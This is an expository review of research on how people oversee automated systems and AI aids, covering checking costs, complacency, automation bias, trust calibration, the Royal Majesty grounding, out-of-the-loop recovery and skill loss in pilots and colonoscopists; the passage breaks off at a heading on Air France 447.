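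| Chance that the output is wrong | Expected saving from a check | Saving the reviewer feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $40 | $4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4 | $0.40 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $2 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.04 |

She stops checking when errors become rarer than 1 in 200, although her employer would want her to continue until they became rarer than 1 in 2,000. Between those two rates, stopping is sensible for her but means far too little checking from everyone else's point of view. Telling her to be more careful would not change her reasons for stopping, which could hold even if she knew the exact error rate.

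More often, she has to estimate the error rate from what she has seen. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and she checks 1,000 cases with an 80% chance of catching each error. The chance that she finds nothing is (1 − 0.0008)^1,000, or about 45%. If the machine were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, the chance would be about 92%. She is therefore only about twice as likely to find nothing if the machine doesn't need checking as if it does.

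Checking less makes this problem worse. If she opens only one in ten of the same 1,000 cases, she makes 100 checks, and her chance of finding no errors rises from 45% to about 92%. The machine seems safer because she has checked fewer cases. This is the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, and it can mislead someone who draws reasonable conclusions from her own experience. Reports of errors from customers or later audits could correct her estimate if they reached her.

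A software update or an unfamiliar kind of case can also raise a machine's error rate without warning. A reviewer who has nearly stopped checking will be slow to notice.

Alternatively, the checks themselves may be poor. If h fell from 80% to 30%, a check would save $1.50 when one case in 1,000 contains an error, and would no longer cover its cost. The prevalence effect makes such a fall plausible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that success in detecting errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. The last condition matters because finding an error saves nothing if the reviewer can't stop it. An employer whose reviewers have a low h would do better to improve the checks, or to drop them and spend the money elsewhere, than to demand more checks.

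### Is "complacency" an explanation or a label?

Researchers could in principle measure complacency by weighing the effort of checking against its likely benefit. In accident reports, the word often means only that an operator missed something that turned out to matter. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) used complacency as its main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that researchers treat as if it were a scientific explanation.

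Dekker and Hollnagel criticized such folk models for three reasons. The models replace one label with another instead of breaking the idea down into things that someone can measure. No observation could prove them false. And people easily extend them to situations that they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people observably do.

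Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, restated the problem with an exchange that John Flach had written some years earlier. In it, an investigator says an operator lost situation awareness because he was complacent, then cites the loss of situation awareness as evidence of the complacency. Dekker's concern is partly about justice. After an accident, anyone can find something that the operator didn't know, and Dekker describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people.

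Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which the critics had also attacked, and cited a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that researchers can define each one by how it is measured, without inferring it from whether something later went wrong. For example, an experimenter can ask operators how much they trust a system before it fails.

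The critics' objection is much stronger against accident reports than against controlled experiments. When investigators of the Tempe crash called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, the phrase added little to the video that showed her looking down. In the 1993 experiment, however, participants had the same tasks whether their software's reliability was constant or changing, so the difference in how many failures they noticed needs an explanation, whether or not it is called complacency.

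But the 1993 experiment counted missed failures without establishing how often people should have looked, so Moray and Inagaki's criticism of it is valid. Researchers can fix this by recording where people look or how often they open the underlying evidence, and comparing that with a standard set in advance. Parasuraman and Manzey's own definition of complacency refers to monitoring below some standard or optimal level, which supports much of the critics' argument.

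Moray and Inagaki showed that missing a signal doesn't prove complacency. Some people may still look too seldom, so Dekker goes too far when he says that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "nonsense". The disagreement has since widened. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the field's common view of people as components of work systems, which they trace to mechanical analogies of Newton's time.

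### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) records in unusual detail what the officers checked.

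The ship's autopilot steered by position data from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. Those estimates did not account for wind or current, and the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise the switch. For more than 34 hours, the ship drifted away from its route while the display showed it on course.

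The receiver showed small messages, "DR" and "SOL", to indicate that it had stopped using satellite positions. The officers apparently read the coordinates next to these messages every hour without paying attention to the messages themselves. They noticed them immediately after the grounding.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain had instructed. The captain came to the bridge repeatedly, looked at the chart and the radar map, and asked three times about the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. But the plotted positions all came from the GPS, and the map depended on the same data. Repeating these checks every minute would not have revealed the fault, because h in the cost calculation was close to zero.

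The crew could have checked the GPS against a separate receiver on the same bridge. It used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, testified that he didn't normally use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with a GPS error that the captain put at 15 miles or more a few hours later.

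Comparing the two positions would have taken perhaps a minute. If the comparison cost $2 and caught 80% of GPS faults, and if one undetected fault in 100 led to a $7 million grounding, it would have been worth making if the chance of a fault was above about 1 in 28,000. The 80% and one-in-100 figures are guesses, but the example suggests that because the check was so cheap, the officers could have had good reason to look at the other receiver even if they were right that the GPS almost never failed.

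Other evidence appeared on the last evening. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the entrance buoy. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, but he reported it to the captain as the buoy without mentioning this. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes would not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly before the grounding, he also took no action when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

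The feedback loop fits the chief officer better than the second officer. The ship had used GPS for its autopilot since entering service in 1992, and the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on its bridge, so he had had a long time to learn that the system worked. The second officer had joined the company only on 1 May and had stood watch alone for about three weeks, so his reliance can't have come from years of faultless use on this ship. He may have adopted his colleagues' habits, or never learned how the system could fail.

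A depth alarm could have warned him without any change in those habits. Officers usually set it to sound when less than 3 metres of water remained under the keel, but on this voyage it was set to 0 metres, the setting used in port. At the usual setting, it would have sounded several times, possibly as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course, the cruise line's poor training, and the deficient design of the bridge system. *On Your Watch*, an article on automation in navigation, examines the automation's role in the same events and argues for automated systems that work better as members of a team. On the Royal Majesty, that could have meant an autopilot that sounded an alarm when it lost its satellite data.

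## Why do people follow wrong advice when the evidence against it is in view?

People sometimes follow wrong advice because they never check the evidence against it, or because they look at the evidence without taking it in. On the Royal Majesty, the letters "DR" appeared beside the coordinates that the officers read every hour. Other people understand the evidence and follow the machine anyway. But following advice that is usually right can be sensible, so a few cases of following wrong advice don't establish a bias.

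### The false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

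Some pilots also remembered seeing several of the other indicators and cited them to justify the shutdown, although the simulator had shown none of them. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it happened again in a 2001 experiment. She thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. It is hard to know whether a pilot misread the displays during the emergency or filled in the missing signs later to make sense of what he had done. If he misread them at the time, he was following his own rule about needing more than one sign, and he made a mistake of perception.

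This experiment had no group flying without the alerting system, so it can't show how much the false message added to the pilots' errors. The flight was also simulated, so shutting down an engine put nobody at risk. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with a more useful comparison, in which 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition.

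### People with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a proper comparison in 1999, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

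Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, no advice on six and a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
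| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. The silent events are the clearest evidence of an effect, because both groups faced the same events on the same displays.

The aid still improved the total score. But someone who obeyed every prompt and ignored the gauges would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added less than one correct response in 100. On average, they responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but mishandled five of the events on which its advice was right.

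### Saving effort

Skitka and her colleagues thought that most people do whatever takes the least mental effort, and that following an aid takes little. If so, people make commission errors because they don't look at the gauges, and the errors should disappear when looking takes no effort.

Three further studies in Skitka's report tested this with 200 students and written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. In each scenario, a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. The students read what both indicated and how reliable each was, then chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no general preference for the computer when they could see both sources, which suggests that many people in the simulator had failed to check. But the scenarios were much easier than flying,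 because the students had no second task and didn't have to work out from experience how reliable the computer was.

Students in the scenarios also preferred acting to doing nothing. In the nuclear version, they leaned towards the computer (0.36) when it recommended a shutdown and towards the gauges (−0.38) when the gauges indicated that one was needed. A false fire warning also calls for action, so this preference may explain some of the errors that researchers attribute to automation.

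One result from the simulator fits the effort account poorly. Students with the aid found the session as difficult as those without it, reported trying as hard, and followed the moving target no better. If they were saving effort by not checking the gauges, they seem to have gained little from it.

### Authority and shared responsibility

People may also follow a computer because they think it knows better. Aviation Today lists this among the explanations that Skitka's group proposed, comparing the computer to an authority figure. The scenario studies weaken this explanation, because students did not favour the computer when it and the gauges were equally reliable. The students in the simulator didn't think especially highly of the aid either. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. A more modest version of the explanation is that people doubt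 themselves. When the computer surprises a pilot who hasn't been following events closely, he may assume that he has missed something.

Sharing a task with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. People clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watch-keeping task as people working alone. In her own simulator study, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). These correlations are strong for 39 people, but the students answered the questions after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid for other reasons might have described it that way afterwards. Mosier reports a similar pattern among the 1998 pilots, who checked the automation more if they felt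 accountable for how they used it.

### Anchoring on the advice

Anchoring means judging a question from a starting point and adjusting too little. Someone who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to keep it, and may read unclear evidence in its favour. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* by varying whether 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays saw the AI's advice before or after forming a view. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

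So order matters, but it's unclear whether recording an answer first keeps people from anchoring on the AI's answer or anchors them on their own. Anchoring also can't explain why some pathologists in Rosbach's experiment abandoned their own initial assessment for the AI's.

### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which evidence people opened before accepting advice. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

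One group of 14 students worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed faults, and in two of them it also recommended actions or carried them out. The experimenters warned the students with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified that fault correctly.

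Only 7 of those 18 had skipped some of the necessary evidence. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

Manzey and colleagues think that most of the 11 students had kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to what they saw. They doubt that these students weighed the contrary readings and rejected them, because the contradiction was plain and the students had shown no sign of noticing it. If so, these students don't clearly fit either weak or strong automation bias, because they looked at the evidence but didn't use it in their judgment.

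Reading times are indirect evidence of attention, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation just after each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. They concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the evidence without taking it in.

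The effort of checking still mattered in the first experiment. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary evidence when a fault was simple to check, but 91.1% when checking also meant intervening in the system. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked fully. How often people fail to check the evidence, rather than check it and miss the contradiction, therefore varies a good deal even within one laboratory task.

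### Trust and its calibration

Nobody can check everything a complicated machine does, so people have to decide how far to trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. This trust depends on beliefs about how well the machine performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do.

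In this model, these beliefs shape how much a person trusts the machine, trust shapes whether she intends to rely on it, and she usually acts on that intention. Using the machine gives her new experience, which changes her beliefs. If she stops using it, her beliefs can stop changing because she no longer sees whether the machine has improved.

Trust can match a machine's reliability on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two measures to calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

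Suppose a pharmacist's software is right for 99% of pills with clear imprints and 80% of pills with worn ones. If the two kinds are equally common and she expects it to be right about 90% of the time on both, her trust almost matches its average accuracy. But her trust has poor resolution because it doesn't change with the imprint, so she will check too much when the imprint is clear and too little when it is worn.

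Even people who trust a system the right amount can make bad decisions, because other factors also affect whether they rely on it. A pharmacist who is behind on her work may accept advice she doubts. Someone who trusts the software little may still follow it if she trusts her own judgment even less. Reported trust can also fall without changing a yes-or-no decision. If a person accepts any recommendation she trusts at 4 out of 7 or more, she will still accept one when her trust in it drops from 6 to 5.

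### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less and still accepted it

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and acceptance separately. In this online pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 invented patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether they had been right.

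Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also failed to accept 112 of the 680 correct ones, about one in six, though in 26 of those cases time ran out before anyone answered.

Signal detection theory suggests that participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and somewhat inclined to accept the advice, rather than heavily biased towards the machine. If a wrong recommendation is the signal and rejecting it is the report, the pooled figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.5. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, participants would still have accepted about 31% of the wrong recommendations, and their share of correct decisions would have risen only from 66% to 69%.

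This calculation is rough because it treats 68 people as one, but it suggests that the participants' main problem was judging the cases. That would be unsurprising for nurses, since diagnosis is not their usual work. Choudhury and colleagues caution that the averages don't show that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The study also can't show how many mistakes the advice caused, because it had no group that judged the same cases without advice.

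### When following wrong advice is sensible

Anyone who follows a good adviser will sometimes follow it into a mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an aid is right 94% of the time, a person alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

(0.94 × 0.20) / (0.94 × 0.20 + 0.06 × 0.80) ≈ 80%

When the person and the aid disagree, she should follow the aid, even though she will give up a correct answer one time in five. If she were right 97% of the time on her own, the aid would be right in only about 33% of disagreements, and she should trust herself. A person who follows the aid into an error may therefore have been using a good policy or a bad one.

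A control group shows whether wrong advice did any harm. Skitka's students without an aid missed 3% of the critical events, and nearly all the students without one in the 2012 experiment found the fault. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern for detecting conflicts between aircraft. People with an aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

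But a control group alone can't show that following the advice was unreasonable. That also depends on whether people had contrary evidence they could use, and the 1999 and 2012 experiments come close to showing that they did. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so once they had read a gauge, the aid's good record gave them no reason to side with it. Manzey's students had passed a test on diagnosing the faults, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

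In the 2012 experiment, the students with an aid diagnosed about 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, against 91% for the group without one. They still did better overall when the aid's one wrong diagnosis is counted. These results are a good reason to give people the aid, but a poor reason to rely on them to catch its failures, since more than two in five of the aided students let the wrong diagnosis through.

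### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that would do better than they would. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. Their participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

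Differences between the tasks may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Dietvorst's participants saw the errors clearly and then made a deliberate choice about whom to rely on. In the automation-bias experiments, people were busy, the aid was already running, and they often had no sign that it had failed. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment fits this explanation, since failures that students experienced affected them more than a run of correct advice.

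How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they would use instead. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

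People don't always become averse to using an AI after seeing it make errors. Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right. It was wrong more often than not, yet trust fell over the session in only one of the two sets of cases. Choudhury and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and much more on their own judgment. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty and presumably had firm opinions of their own.

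## What happens when a monitor has to take over?

A monitor who has to take over may have lost awareness of the situation, skill at the task, or both. She can lose awareness within minutes and regain it once she has had time to catch up. Skill fades more slowly, and better information on the screen won't restore it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to automate, so the operators are left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, and he may have given little thought to helping them do these. The operators usually have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

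Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

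An operator who takes over also needs to know how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would never have had that practice. The same worry now extends to people who hand their work to AI agents.

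Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual is going on. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

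Monitoring is no easier, because people watch poorly when little happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept.

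Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Ironically, employers teach operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to think when the procedures don't fit. Hollnagel and Dekker extend this point to human factors engineering in general, arguing that the field treats variation in how people work as a liability even though its usual solutions depend on people's ability to adapt.

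Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and on examples from industry, and did not test the whole argument herself. She described one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. Researchers have since tested two predictions of her argument: that people recover from failures less well when more of the work has been automated, and that those who mostly monitor lose skill.

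### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An operator might read that the pressure in a tank is falling, realise that a valve is leaking, and foresee that a pump will run dry in ten minutes. The operator could also read every gauge correctly and still fail at comprehension. To measure awareness, researchers often pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask people about the current state of the system.

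Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used this idea to study recovery from a failure. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends a choice using stored rules. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the system. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide alone.

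People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Full automation mainly reduced people's understanding of the situation, though they still knew the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route have to relate the facts to a goal, but they can skip this step if they only watch the system choose.

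The out-of-the-loop problem is different from complacency. A complacent monitor doesn't look at the display often enough, but a monitor who looks often can still understand too little to take over quickly. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, distinguishes detecting that a system has failed from understanding the state it is in. An alarm can speed up detection without helping much with understanding.

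*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. This doesn't prove that awareness improves performance, because skilled people may do better on both measures. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an Australian study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving themselves, and overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond.

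### Does more automation make recovery worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it did more of a given step in a task or took over later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a system that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses.

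For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
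| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but tended to reduce awareness and make recovery from failures worse. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show only the direction of these effects. A designer can't use them to estimate how much longer recovery would take, or how often the automation would have to fail before the losses exceeded the gains.

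Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, hardly changed in three and improved in one. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people tend to remember what they work out themselves better than what they are given. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Both came from Manzey's group, and one was the space-capsule experiment described in the previous section. Keeping people involved in choosing actions is a reasonable precaution, but there is little evidence that the trade-off worsens sharply when automation starts choosing them.

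### The nuclear control-room studies

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these results applied to professionals in complicated workplaces. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Those four gave little support for the trade-off.

But some of those studies could not have shown worse recovery because they didn't measure it, including Sarter and Schroeder's study of airline pilots and Cummings and Mitchell's study of military personnel. Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers did measure it. The controllers did worse when the software failed than when they worked without it, but the meta-analysis recorded no effect because its ranking method treated any statistically non-significant difference as no difference.

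In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. A valve failed to close during the procedures. More automation didn't significantly worsen the crews' handling of the fault or change their workload, and it increased their measured situation awareness.

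Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer support kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve performance in that case.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
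- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't test both sides of the trade-off.

The second and fourth objections seem the strongest. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes across crews, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. The rise in measured awareness was borderline (p = 0.05), while the operators' reports of out-of-the-loop problems showed a clearer trend in the opposite direction.

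The first objection is weaker when applied to real work, because operators often have to deal with a fault in the plant while their automation is running normally, and someone who has lost track of the plant should have difficulty with that too. But the objection does mean that the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the support itself disappears.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their conclusion. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, summarised their other evidence. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers identified 17 occasions when operators had probably fallen out of the loop, asked experts to examine them, and found no sign of the expected loss of performance. In an earlier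 experiment on automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance when something failed. The summary describes that experiment's participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is unclear how many were licensed.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can rank real workplaces by degree of automation. They tried to check experts' classifications of six nuclear scenarios by counting what the automation did, but they could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different formula. Several airlines had a similar problem with policies that defined fixed levels of automation, because pilots can combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways. These airlines later let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

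Professionals may cope better than students because they understand the system and know where to look. On this evidence, designers shouldn't assume that the laboratory trade-off will be as strong in a control room, or that trained operators are immune to it.

### Pilots' skills

The laboratory experiments test people after minutes or hours of automation, so they reveal little about skill loss over a career. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

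The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

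This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected fine manual control to deteriorate, but these pilots had largely kept it. Years of hand flying early in their careers may have made the skill last, in which case younger pilots might do worse. Their weakness in cognitive tasks fits her account better. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't show that the pilots had ever been better at these tasks.

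The distinction is useful for deciding what people should practise. Flying a few landings by hand would maintain the skill these pilots had mostly kept, but might do little for navigation or diagnosis.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works, and it improves detection while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

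In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined what happened when doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies worked without it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

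Before they started using AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed at the same time. The study had no group of similar doctors who never used AI. The period after AI was introduced was also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them using AI) compared with 795 before, so hurried or tired doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

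In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But given how much AI raised detection in the randomised trials, the result suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill may have changed.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have picked up a habit of searching less carefully because they expected the software to mark growths for them. They may instead have lost some skill, but three months seems a short time for that to happen to someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors through a period without AI, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

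Even if the finding is taken at face value, it would not be a reason to avoid AI. If AI raised detection by 9 percentage points when it was on, and using it lowered detection by 6 points when it was off, doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. The patients examined without it would be worse off, which matters most at hospitals where the system is often unavailable.

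As of October 2026, the evidence Sánchez reviewed still included no confirmation of the Polish study's result. Of the nine primary studies behind the review's main findings, only the Polish study examined retained skill after AI use. Sánchez concludes that single studies of this kind can suggest a hypothesis but don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months, then compare how well both groups do without it.

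### Air France 447

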